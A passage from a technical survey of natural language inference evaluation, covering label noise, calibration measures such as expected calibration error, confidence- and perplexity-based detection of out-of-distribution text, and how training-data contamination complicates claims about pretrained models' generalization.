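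Wrong labels have a similar effect. If a share *w* of the labels is wrong, and the errors fall at random on the other two labels, a model whose true accuracy is *a* will have a measured accuracy of

*a(1 − w) + (1 − a)w/2*

The second term covers cases where the model's prediction matches an incorrect label. With a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy is 86.6% if 4% of the labels are wrong and 69.6% if 24% are. Measured accuracy therefore differs by 17 points between the two sets, even though the model's true accuracy is the same on both.

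Those two error rates come from Stacey and colleagues' inspection of SNLI's training data. They judged the label to be wrong in 4% of ordinary pairs, 24% of the pairs on which the model was least certain, and 54% of those it misclassified. Each figure is based on 50 pairs and one researcher's judgement, but the steep increase suggests that selecting pairs because models fail on them also selects labelling mistakes. Careful checking can prevent this, as it did for ANLI.

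Agreement between annotators can help identify noisy datasets, but it does not reliably predict model scores. Among Yang and colleagues' 19 datasets, Climate-FEVER and the QAGS XSUM summaries have almost equally low agreement, 0.33 and 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same OLMo model scored 51.3 on Climate-FEVER and 72.6 on QAGS XSUM. QAGS XSUM has only two labels, which accounts for some of the difference.

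#### Comparing with a model trained on the target dataset

To separate difficulty from the effect of a new distribution, a researcher can train a second model on the target dataset. Let *A(P, Q)* be the accuracy on dataset *Q* of a model trained on dataset *P*. Then

*A(P, P) − A(P, Q) = [A(P, P) − A(Q, Q)] + [A(Q, Q) − A(P, Q)]*

The left side is the ordinary accuracy gap. The first bracket is how much harder *Q* is than *P* when each model is tested on the kind of data it was trained on, and the second is the accuracy lost by training on *P* instead of *Q*. Only the second concerns transfer. It compares models on a fixed test set, and this kind of comparison also removed most of the apparent asymmetry between SNLI and MNLI.

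Results from two papers allow a rough estimate of how much of the accuracy drop on WANLI is due to its difficulty and how much to poor transfer from MNLI. Yuan and colleagues' T5-3B, trained on MNLI, scored 90.6% on MNLI and 65.2% on WANLI, a gap of about 25 points. Gupta and colleagues trained the larger T5-11B on WANLI itself, and it scored 78.3%. About 12 points of the gap are therefore due to difficulty and 13 to transfer. A T5-3B trained on WANLI would presumably score a little below 78.3%, which would increase the share due to difficulty. So about half of the apparent failure to generalize would remain even if the model were trained on WANLI.

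The same calculation would be less reliable for ANLI, because its test set is OOD even for a model trained on ANLI.

Testing a model before fine-tuning is another way to check whether one test set is harder than another. Before Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini, it scored 17 points lower on WANLI than on SNLI, though this comparison is fair only if its pretraining data included neither dataset. Fine-tuning on SNLI widened the gap to 30 points, but 10.2 of the additional 13 points came from higher accuracy on SNLI and only 2.8 from lower accuracy on WANLI. The wider gap alone would therefore make fine-tuning look much more harmful to accuracy on WANLI than it was.

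A model trained on the target dataset is an imperfect reference, however. If it has too little training data, as with RTE, transfer appears to lose no accuracy or even to gain some. The model can also learn the target's spurious cues and its particular labelling rule, which raises *A(Q, Q)* and makes transfer look worse than it is. Testing a hypothesis-only model on the target would show how much the cues could contribute, and relabelling a sample of the target under the training set's instructions would show how much the labelling rule could.

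## How the choice of test set changes conclusions about confidence

An NLI classifier gives a probability to each label, and its confidence is the probability of the label it picks. If confidence is a good guide to accuracy, users can rely on the confident answers and check the rest, even on data where the model makes many mistakes. Researchers' conclusions about whether confidence stays reliable on OOD data depend heavily on which data they use.

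### Expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *n* predictions into bins by confidence and compute

*ECE = Σₖ (bₖ/n) × |acc(k) − conf(k)|*

where *bₖ* is the number of predictions in bin *k*, *acc(k)* is the share of them that are correct, and *conf(k)* is their mean confidence. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins:

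| Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 92% | 3 points |
| 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 20 | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.5 points. The model is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the last one, but ECE does not reflect the direction of the error.

Over all 100 predictions, mean confidence is 83.5% and accuracy is 80%. The difference is only 3.5 points because the underconfidence in the last bin cancels some of the overconfidence in the others. Cancelling can only shrink the overall difference, so

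*ECE ≥ |mean confidence − accuracy|*

If a model's accuracy falls from 90% on one dataset to 78% on another while its mean confidence stays at 90%, its ECE on the second dataset is at least 12 points, regardless of how the predictions are binned.

### Selecting for overconfidence

Choosing test sets because accuracy falls on them also selects for overconfidence, unless confidence falls too. For example, Yuan and colleagues' T5-large lost 44 points of accuracy on the three NLI sets in BOSS and 13 on the four they left out. If its mean confidence had stayed equal to its MNLI accuracy, it would have looked severely overconfident on the first group and moderately overconfident on the second, with an average ECE of at least 44 points and 13 points respectively.

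Testing a model only on its own errors has an even stronger effect. Suppose a model is right on 90% of MNLI's pairs and gives every answer a confidence of 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated. On the 10% that it gets wrong, its accuracy is 0% and its ECE is 90 points, although the model hasn't changed. BERT-Large scored 0% on ANLI's first round by construction. The most probable of three labels always has a probability of at least a third, so BERT-Large's ECE there must be at least 33 points. A finding of overconfidence is more informative when nobody used the model's errors to choose the test data.

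### Calibration from SNLI to MNLI

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, carried out an early test of whether pretrained models stay calibrated on another dataset. They trained four models on SNLI, two of them pretrained (BERT and RoBERTa), and tested them on both SNLI and MNLI. The results below are averages over five training runs, with ECE in percentage points:

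| Model | SNLI accuracy | SNLI ECE | MNLI accuracy | MNLI ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.6 | 1.02 | 57.1 | 8.79 |
| ESIM | 88.3 | 1.33 | 60.9 | 12.78 |
| BERT | 90.0 | 2.54 | 73.5 | 7.03 |
| RoBERTa | 91.2 | 1.93 | 78.8 | 3.62 |

RoBERTa's ECE of 3.62 on MNLI is low for a model that lost more than 12 points of accuracy. By the inequality above, its mean confidence was at least 89.3% on SNLI and at most 82.4% on MNLI, so it fell by at least 6.9 points. Desai and Durrett concluded that pretrained models are much better calibrated out-of-domain than older models.

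MNLI is a fairly easy test of that conclusion, since its builders adopted SNLI's method and labels. Desai and Durrett also studied the task of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. They trained on SWAG and tested on HellaSWAG, whose wrong answers were picked to fool models. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 41.7%, and its ECE rose from 1.76 to 11.93. Its mean confidence fell by at least 27 points, much more than on MNLI, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy.

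Measured calibration can differ even between parts of HellaSWAG. Desai and Durrett split its development data into two halves of 5,021 examples, one for development and one for testing. BERT had an ECE of 12.62 on the test half and 2.24 on the development half. RoBERTa's accuracy was 41.7% on the test half and 59.0% on the development half. That difference is far too large for two random halves, so the split was presumably not random.

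The NLI figures vary between training runs too. Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, report a standard deviation of 3.2 points for RoBERTa's ECE of 3.62 on MNLI. Later researchers still used training on SNLI and testing on MNLI as a standard test, and competed over small improvements. Park and Caragea reduced RoBERTa's ECE on MNLI to 1.41, and Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, reduced it to 1.57 with a different training method. That 0.16-point difference is much smaller than the 1.9-point standard deviation Park and Caragea report for their result.

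### Temperature scaling and other corrections

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training. A classifier computes a score *zᵢ* for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number *T*:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)*

For scores of 3, 1 and 0, the top label has a probability of 84% when the temperature *T* is 1 and 63% when *T* is 2. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same.

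Desai and Durrett chose *T* on development data from the training dataset and applied it to both test sets. They also tried label smoothing, which trains the model towards probabilities such as 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 instead of 1, 0 and 0. Park and Caragea later tested mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels. RoBERTa's ECE was as follows, where the model in the last column learned from SWAG:

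| Method | SNLI | MNLI | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.93 | 3.62 | 11.93 |
| Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | 0.84 | 1.46 | 11.22 |
| Label smoothing | 6.38 | 4.50 | 2.14 |
| Mixup | 7.67 | 16.85 | 7.02 |

The choice of test set changes how training methods rank on calibration. On MNLI, ordinary training with temperature scaling is best and mixup is very poor. On HellaSWAG, label smoothing is by far the best, and mixup also beats ordinary training. Desai and Durrett recommend label smoothing for out-of-domain data, but it made calibration worse for RoBERTa on NLI. Label smoothing discourages high confidence on all data, which helps where a model is very overconfident, as on HellaSWAG, but can hurt where its confidence was already about right.

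Desai and Durrett also looked for the best temperature for each test set. For RoBERTa it was 1.16 on SNLI, 1.25 on MNLI and 2.77 on HellaSWAG. They suggest that the temperature may be closely related to the size of the shift.

Their own results for paraphrase detection make this doubtful. A RoBERTa model trained on pairs of Quora questions lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on pairs of tweets, but its best temperature there was 2.79, almost the same as on HellaSWAG, where accuracy fell by 41 points. A fitted temperature shows how much a model's confidence needs correcting, so if confidence fell in line with accuracy, the best temperature would stay near 1 however different the new data was. Fitting a temperature also takes labelled examples from the new dataset, so the temperature can't replace the distances that researchers compute from unlabelled text.

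### More distant NLI test sets

HANS shows how much calibration can change when a familiar cue stops working. BERT was almost always right on HANS's entailment pairs and usually wrong on the others. A model that answered "entailment" with 95% confidence on every pair would have an ECE of 5 points on the entailment half, 95 on the other half, and 45 on the whole set. A temperature that lowered its confidence to 50% would bring the ECE on the whole set to zero, but its confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers. The same temperature would make the model badly underconfident on MNLI.

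The number of labels complicates ECE on HANS as well. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) averages the accuracies for the two labels because a random three-label model is biased towards non-entailment on HANS. The bias affects confidence too. If a model gives each of MNLI's three labels a probability of one third, adding neutral and contradiction together gives non-entailment a probability of 67%. Only half of HANS's pairs have that label, so the model's ECE is 17 points, even though it was as uncertain as possible before the labels were merged.

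*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) measured calibration on HANS for newer models. Most are "decision models", language models that return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. ECE was about 18 points for models with fewer than a billion parameters and between 2.5 and 8.7 points for those with at least 3 billion. Larger models, at least, can therefore remain well calibrated on a test in which word overlap is misleading.

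The lower figures are uncertain because Delaunay used only 300 pairs. With ten bins of 30 predictions and a true accuracy of 80% in each, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 6 points on average by chance. An ECE of 18 points is too high to explain this way.

The correlation between a cue and a label can also reverse between the training data and the test set. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) used a version of MNLI in which words such as "no" and "never" correlate positively with contradiction in the training data and negatively in the OOD data. A standard model scored 82.9% in-distribution and 65.5% on its worst OOD group. A model trained to rely less on the cue scored 81.5% and 77.4%. Kumar and colleagues set each model's temperature so that its mean confidence matched its in-distribution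 accuracy. If confidence then stayed the same on the worst group, the standard model would be overconfident by 17 points and the other model by 4.

Across their datasets, which are mostly images, the standard models had an average expected calibration error of 1.6 points in-distribution and 11.3 points on OOD data, compared with 2.3 and 6.8 for the more robust models. The more confident model was also not always the more accurate one. On a set of satellite measurements from Africa, the robust model was 5 points more accurate than the standard one but 6 points less confident.

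On ANLI, some models' accuracy is low enough to rule out good calibration. Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 31.1%, slightly below 33.3%, the lowest confidence a three-label model can have. If its mean confidence were 80%, its ECE would be at least 48.9 points. "Calibrated out-of-domain" is a fair description of RoBERTa on MNLI, but not on ANLI, which people built from such models' mistakes.

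### Confidence as a sign that an input is OOD

Researchers also use confidence to detect OOD inputs. If a model is less sure about unfamiliar text, a system could flag every input on which its confidence is below some threshold. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues compared this method with one based on perplexity. They took RoBERTa's highest label probability as its confidence. For perplexity, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the text of the training dataset and measured how poorly it predicted each new text:

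*perplexity = exp( −(1/m) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) )*

Here *m* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and *p(wₜ | …)* is the probability GPT-2 assigns to token *wₜ* given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10.

The AUROC of each method is below, next to the accuracy gap. An AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Trained on | OOD set | Accuracy gap | Confidence | Perplexity |
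|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RTE | 22.6 | 78.7 | 94.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 12.2 | 75.6 | 96.7 |
| MNLI | RTE | 8.3 | 76.5 | 68.0 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 4.4 | 56.1 | 75.7 |
| RTE | MNLI | −2.2 | 55.5 | 81.4 |
| RTE | SNLI | −6.9 | 45.1 | 81.2 |

Perplexity is the better detector in five of the six cases. How well confidence detects OOD text depends closely on the accuracy gap. It does fairly well where accuracy falls a lot, and is close to guessing where accuracy hardly changes. The model trained on RTE was more accurate on SNLI than on RTE and tended to be more confident on SNLI too, which is why the AUROC for confidence is below 50.

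If a calibrated model is equally accurate on two datasets, its average confidence must be the same on both, so a threshold on confidence will usually do little to separate them. A model that generalizes perfectly would therefore be a poor detector of new text, since it would be as accurate on that text as on familiar text.

Arora and colleagues checked whether poor training alone could explain the low AUROCs, using a simulation where they knew the true probability of each label. Changing only the features unrelated to the label did not affect the ideal classifier's confidence, so poor training cannot be the whole explanation.

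Which detector is better depends on the definition of OOD. If OOD data is anything from another dataset, confidence fails as a detector between MNLI and SNLI, with an AUROC of 56.1. If it is data on which the model does worse, there was little to detect, since accuracy fell by only 4.4 points. The second definition is closer to what a user needs when deciding whether to trust an answer, while the first suits someone checking whether the incoming text has changed.

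#### Failures on challenge sets

Both methods have trouble with challenge sets. These are the AUROCs for models trained on MNLI, with HANS first and then the six parts of the Stress Test:

| Test | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 55.0 | 98.3 |
| Word overlap | 61.7 | 42.4 |
| Negation | 60.5 | 44.5 |
| Spelling error | 57.7 | 43.9 |
| Length mismatch | 51.6 | 19.6 |
| Numerical reasoning | 75.8 | 27.5 |
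| Antonymy | 55.3 | 4.5 |

Confidence fails on HANS because high word overlap was good evidence of entailment in MNLI. HANS examples still have high overlap, so the model stays confident, but overlap no longer predicts the label. The AUROC of 55.0 is almost the same as the 56.1 between MNLI and SNLI. The model is confident on both SNLI and HANS, but it is usually right on SNLI and often wrong on HANS, so an AUROC near 50 can't be interpreted without knowing the accuracy.

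Perplexity does very well on HANS, whose template sentences are unlike MNLI's text. On the antonym test it does much worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 4.5, which means the ordinary MNLI text had the higher perplexity in more than 95% of random comparisons. Each antonym hypothesis repeats its premise with one word changed, and language models predict repeated text very easily.

Repetition has the same effect on the length test, whose premises end in a repeated phrase. Suppose a text has four tokens, each with probability 1/10, and someone adds four predictable tokens, each with probability 1/2. The perplexity drops from 10 to √20, or about 4.5, so the text appears more familiar even though the addition makes it stranger.

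Flagging unusually low perplexity instead would turn the antonym score of 4.5 into 95.5, but it would also turn the HANS score of 98.3 into 1.7, so a researcher would have to know beforehand which kind of shift to expect. Flagging both extremes might help with these two tests, but it would do little for the spelling and word-overlap tests, where the changes are so small that perplexity stays close to that of ordinary MNLI pairs.

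### Calibration when annotators disagree

ECE treats each answer as either right or wrong. But people disagree about the label for many NLI pairs, so it is less clear what a model's confidence should match.

The same predictions can look badly underconfident or perfectly calibrated depending on how a dataset's builders settled disagreements between annotators. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators label each pair in a test set as entailment and 40 as neutral, and a model gives those labels probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the gold label is the majority label, the model's accuracy is 100% and its ECE is 40 points. If each gold label instead comes from one randomly chosen annotator, the model's expected accuracy is 60% and it is perfectly calibrated.

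Datasets handle annotator disagreement differently, which matters when comparing a model's calibration across them. SNLI's test labels are majority votes, while SciTail includes only sentences on which most annotators agreed. A model whose probabilities match human opinion could therefore have a higher expected calibration error on one dataset than on the other, even if it represents that opinion equally well on both.

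An alternative is to compare the model's probabilities with the full distribution of human labels. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, did this for 341 MNLI pairs that have 100 labels each in ChaosNLI. One of their measures is the total variation distance,

*TVD = ½ Σᵧ |p_model(y) − p_human(y)|*

which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they share no labels. For the pair above, a model that is 100% sure of entailment has a distance of 0.4.

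GPT-4o's average distance from the 100 labels was 0.289. It fell to 0.223 when the prompt included four expert labels for each pair with the experts' explanations, and to 0.226 when the explanations came from a model instead. MNLI's own five labels per pair had a distance of 0.295, so GPT-4o was about as close to the larger group's opinion as the original five labels were. Matching them is a modest result, because five votes estimate a distribution poorly. For example, five random votes from a 60–40 split differ from it by 0.17 on average.

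Chen, Peng and colleagues then trained smaller models on label distributions and tested them on ANLI, which they count as OOD. RoBERTa's F1 score on the first round was 0.29 after training on single MNLI labels and 0.36 after training on ChaosNLI's distributions. Both scores are close to chance, and ANLI's builders had chosen its pairs to fool models much like the one trained on single labels. The experiment can't show whether training on distributions improved the model's confidence on ANLI, since nobody has collected 100 labels for each ANLI pair.

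A change in the labelling rule can also look like a loss of calibration. ChaosNLI's workers had no explicit instruction to assume that the premise and hypothesis describe the same event. A model that had learned to assume this would confidently predict "contradiction" on some pairs that the workers labelled neutral, and so would count as overconfident. Lowering its confidence with temperature scaling would improve its ECE, but the model would still make the same assumption.

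### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model that answers in text offers two kinds of confidence. Researchers can read off the probability of the token that expresses the label, or they can ask the model to state how sure it is. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, measured both on samples of 1,000 examples from several datasets. Two were MNLI and MSciNLI, which consists of scientific text. The ECE before any correction was:

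| Model | Dataset | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MNLI | 2.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | MNLI | 29.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MSciNLI | 35.0 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MSciNLI | 29.8 | 4.9 |

On MNLI, token probabilities are much better calibrated than stated confidence for Llama, but the reverse is true for Qwen, so neither kind of confidence is better for every model. These models are small or older, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Still, the claim that "language models are overconfident on NLI" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of confidence.

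Jawad and Caragea test a change of dataset without any fine-tuning on MNLI. MSciNLI differs from MNLI in genre and has four labels instead of three. The ECE of token probabilities rose from 2.8 on MNLI to 25.8 on MSciNLI for Llama, and from 29.4 to 38.6 for Qwen.

Qwen's ECE was higher on MSciNLI than on MNLI because it made more errors. Jawad and Caragea also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model's confidence is always 100%, its Brier score and ECE both equal its error rate. Qwen's Brier score and ECE were almost the same on MNLI (29.9 and 29.4) and identical on MSciNLI (38.6), so it must have been nearly certain of almost every answer. A harder test set would have raised its ECE further.

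Jawad and Caragea's correction method, CaliDist, adds misleading remarks to the input, such as "This sentence contradicts the premise", and lowers the model's confidence when its answers and confidence are unstable. It has two settings, which they fitted on 200 labelled examples from each dataset. The method reduced the ECE of Qwen's token probabilities on MNLI from 29.4 to between 6.4 and 11.0, depending on the type of remark, and left Llama's almost unchanged. Temperature scaling raised Llama's ECE from 2.8 to 5.8.

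Settings fitted on MNLI also improved calibration on MSciNLI. This tests whether a correction transfers between datasets, not whether the model's original confidence does. On ContractNLI, CaliDist reduced Llama's ECE from 29.8 to about 4, but that result doesn't involve transfer from MNLI.

Delaunay tests a different shift with HANS, where the main change is in how word overlap relates to the label. The audit also found that the "confidence" field returned by decision models is a fixed rescaling of the highest probability. Rescaling leaves the order of the examples unchanged, so it doesn't affect AUROC, but it can change ECE a great deal. Researchers who report ECE should state whether they computed it from the confidence field or the highest probability.

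Research outside NLI offers some reasons why the two kinds of confidence differ, though none of it concerns a shift between NLI datasets. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the way models represent their chance of being right is almost unrelated to the way they represent the confidence they state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Greater accuracy does not reliably fix this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

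Fine-tuning can make confidence a better or worse guide to the quality of a model's answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well confidence ranked answers by quality in translation, question answering and mathematics. Fine-tuning made the ranking worse in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, and better in 104. About 40% of the changes were statistically significant. Confidence also depended on how similar an answer was to the training data, independently of its quality. If the same happens in NLI, a model fine-tuned on SNLI could become more confident on caption-like pairs without becoming more accurate on them. Only testing it on other kinds of text would show whether the same level of confidence still corresponded to the same accuracy.

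## Which training data counts for a pretrained language model

Definitions of OOD data compare a test set with "the training data". That phrase is clear for an ESIM model trained on SNLI, but a current language model learns from several collections. Its developers pretrain it on web text and usually then tune it on instructions paired with good answers. A researcher may later fine-tune it on an NLI dataset. A test set can therefore be new relative to one of these collections but not to another.

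### Where in training the shift occurs

Besides the type of a shift, GenBench records its "locus", the place in training where it occurs. The taxonomy divides the process into pretraining, training and testing, and has five loci:

| Locus | What differs | NLI example |
|---|---|---|
| Train–test | Training and test data, for a model without pretraining | ESIM trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI |
| Finetune train–test | Fine-tuning and test data | RoBERTa fine-tuned on SNLI and tested on MNLI |
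| Pretrain–train | Pretraining and fine-tuning data, but not fine-tuning and test data | BERT fine-tuned and tested on SNLI |
| Pretrain–test | Pretraining and test data, with no fine-tuning | A language model prompted with ANLI pairs |
| Multiple loci | All stages, with every shift part of the experiment | A study that varies the pretraining text, the fine-tuning set and the test set |

Most NLI papers that report OOD accuracy belong in the second row. The taxonomy has no separate category for instruction tuning, the stage where a model is most likely to be trained on labelled NLI pairs. If instruction tuning counts as part of pretraining, a model tuned on ANLI's training pairs and then prompted with ANLI's test pairs falls under "pretrain–test", although there may be little shift between the two sets.

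### ANLI after fine-tuning on SNLI

FLAN is a large collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. It includes the training splits of ANLI, SNLI, MNLI and RTE. Suppose a researcher takes a model whose developers tuned it on FLAN, fine-tunes it on SNLI and tests it on ANLI. Whether ANLI is new depends on the stage:

| Stage | Data | Is ANLI's test set new? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text | The labelled pairs mostly are, but many premises come from Wikipedia, which the data probably includes |
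| Instruction tuning | FLAN, with ANLI's training split | Only the particular test pairs are |
| Fine-tuning | SNLI | Yes |

ANLI is OOD relative to SNLI by the other-dataset definition, so a paper could fairly report the result as OOD accuracy. But the model has already trained on ANLI, so the shift is much smaller than "fine-tuned on SNLI, tested on ANLI" suggests, although the ANLI test set is still OOD for it in the strict sense.

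Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2 models on at most 128 SNLI examples and counted ANLI as OOD, but the models had probably already been trained on labelled NLI data. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that a subset of FLAN made up between 11% and 17% of the data for OLMo 2's mid-training, a short stage after the main pretraining. They removed FLAN documents that overlapped with their evaluation tasks, but the benchmarks they report for these models include no NLI dataset. FLAN contains NLI data, so unless the subset left it out, the models had seen thousands of labelled NLI pairs before fine-tuning.

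After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest OLMo2 model scored 65.4% on ANLI, while the largest OPT model, which had no instruction data, scored 53.0%. Guessing would get 50%, since Boglioni and colleagues removed the neutral pairs. The other results don't fit well with the explanation that OLMo2 scored higher because its training data included FLAN, which contains ANLI. FLAN also contains MNLI and RTE, and OLMo2 had no real lead on either. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, with the same or nearly the same share of FLAN, scored only 52.3% on ANLI. OLMo2 also had far more pretraining text than OPT. So the experiment can't show how much FLAN contributed or whether OLMo2 learned to do ANLI from SNLI.

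### Three kinds of exposure

"The model has seen this dataset" can mean that its training data included the test items, the dataset's training split, or other examples of the same task. Each affects claims about accuracy or confidence differently.

#### The test items

If the training data contained the test pairs with their labels, the score no longer estimates accuracy on new pairs, even new pairs from the same distribution. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 20% of a test set and gets 70% of the rest right. Its measured accuracy is

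*0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%*

Remembered pairs also make the model look better calibrated. If it is 100% confident on those pairs and 85% confident on new ones, its ECE is 15 points on the new pairs but 0.8 × 15 = 12 points on the whole test set.

The example assumes that a model remembers any item in its training data, which is often false. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much training on a relevant fact improves accuracy on programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could not work out. Singh trained two versions of each model on opposite halves of the facts and compared them on every task. The version trained on the relevant fact scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher than the other, which scored about 25%, the level expected by chance. Even the best model was therefore wrong on nearly two thirds of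 the tasks whose facts it had been trained on, although its training data contained each of those facts 64 times (32 times in each of two formats). Finding a test item in the training data is thus not enough to determine how it affected the score. The size of the effect depends on Singh's training settings, so it can't be used to correct NLI scores.

#### The training split

A model that has trained on ANLI's training split, but not its test pairs, can still get a fair held-out score on ANLI. However, that score can't support a claim about transfer from other data, because the model has had the chance to learn ANLI's style, cues and labelling rule.

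This advantage can be large. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and about as much on the unseen half. Accuracy barely changed on a related benchmark, but the model scored close to chance there, so a small gain would have been hard to see. The experiment did not include NLI, but training on ANLI's training split could improve accuracy on its test pairs in the same way.

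Exposure to the training split also makes "zero-shot" results hard to interpret. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report that two OLMo 3 models scored about 89% on MNLI without fine-tuning, slightly above the 87.8% scored by a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the FLAN data from OLMo 2 as 5% of the mid-training mix. The OLMo 3 models had therefore probably trained on MNLI too, as part of the FLAN data.

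For confidence, the best evidence comes from question answering. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, compared Flan-T5, whose tuning data included their 15 test tasks, with Instruct-T5, a similar model that they tuned themselves on other tasks. They measured how well each model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC here is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one:

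| Model | Test tasks in its tuning data | Accuracy | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, trained stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | yes | 65.7 | 89.2 | 87.3 |
| Instruct-T5 | no | 38.7 | 66.7 | 75.1 |

The accuracies are for answers scored by token probability. The last column is for Hager and colleagues' method, which trains a model to state its confidence in words. Their method clearly outperforms token probability on Instruct-T5 but does slightly worse on Flan-T5. A researcher who tested only Flan-T5 would conclude that the method was not worth using. Flan-T5 also had more tuning data, so exposure to the test tasks may not explain the whole difference between the models. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks the answers, so the table does not show that Flan-T5 had a lower ECE.

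#### The task in general

Finally, suppose the instruction data included MNLI and RTE but nothing from ANLI. ANLI is then a different dataset from any in the model's labelled training data, so good accuracy on it is evidence of generalization from all of those datasets together. If the model was also fine-tuned on 128 SNLI pairs, crediting SNLI with the result would claim too much, because those pairs may have taught the model little more than the answer format. Likewise, good calibration on ANLI could be attributed to the fine-tuning method only after a comparison with the model before fine-tuning.

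Prior exposure to a dataset matters less when a model does poorly on it. Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B on contrast sets, which are groups of slightly different examples, and a model must get every example in a group right. The model had been tuned on the training data for all but one of the datasets, yet it did much worse on whole groups than on the original examples alone. Its failure is more convincing because that training should have helped.

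### What researchers can check

The simplest check is to read what the developers say about their data. Gupta and colleagues chose Mistral-7B for their tests with examples in the prompt because, according to its release information, its instruction data did not include standard NLP training sets through collections such as Super-NaturalInstructions. They thought this fitted the principle of OOD evaluation. This is a sensible reason, and few papers give one. It addresses the labelled training splits that an instruction collection would contain, but not what was in the pretraining text.

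#### Contamination tests

Boglioni and colleagues used two tests to check whether OPT and OLMo2 had seen the NLI test sets. Min-K%++ looks at the tokens to which a model assigns the lowest probability in a text, since a text from the training data should contain fewer very unlikely tokens. The other test has the model complete a test item from its beginning. The results were "inconclusive in most cases". Boglioni and colleagues think they suggest that the models had not memorized the test sets outright, which is plausible because OPT scored near chance on several of them.

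Later work makes it doubtful that Min-K%++ could have settled the matter. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detection methods on OLMo 2, using texts known to be in its training data and closely matched texts known not to be. Min-K%++ had an average AUROC of 56, where 50 is guessing, and the best methods reached 68. Min-K%++ is therefore likely to give an inconclusive result whether or not a model has seen the data. *OLMo-Detect* leaves out FLAN for lack of texts of matching length, so how well these methods detect it is unknown.

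They also found that AUROC could change by as much as 42 points when the two groups of texts differed in other ways. NLI datasets differ in many ways. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied Min-K%++ to OLMo 3 32B and got the highest scores on the first two rounds of ANLI. High scores normally suggest contamination, but the premises in those rounds come from Wikipedia, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the model was trained on the articles rather than the benchmark.

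Tests of whether a model has memorized NLI data can also mislead, because the model can copy a missing word from the other sentence in the pair. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word of each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. On tasks with sentence pairs, the model restored the exact word 43% to 70% of the time, but most of these words also appeared in the other sentence. For words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and the rates for ANLI and MNLI were nearly the same.

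#### Searching the training data

When the training data is public, researchers can search it. Boglioni and colleagues considered searching OLMo 2's but found this harder than expected because it requires an enormous index. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used an existing index of OLMo 2's pretraining text to look for 13-word sequences from each item. They found the premise for 72% of the pairs in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% in MNLI, and they found between 1% and 4% of the longer hypotheses from either dataset. The pretraining text therefore contained much of ANLI's source material but very few of its actual pairs.

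They then checked, for four models, whether accuracy fell by a different amount on altered inputs, such as pairs without nouns, when the premise was in the training data. Of 80 comparisons, seven had a 95% interval for the difference that excluded zero, where chance alone would produce about four, and the seven went in both directions. This is decent evidence that a familiar premise does not make a model more robust to such alterations. However, the index covers only the pretraining mix, and FLAN is in the mid-training mix, so the search missed the data most likely to contain labelled NLI pairs.

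#### Test sets newer than the model

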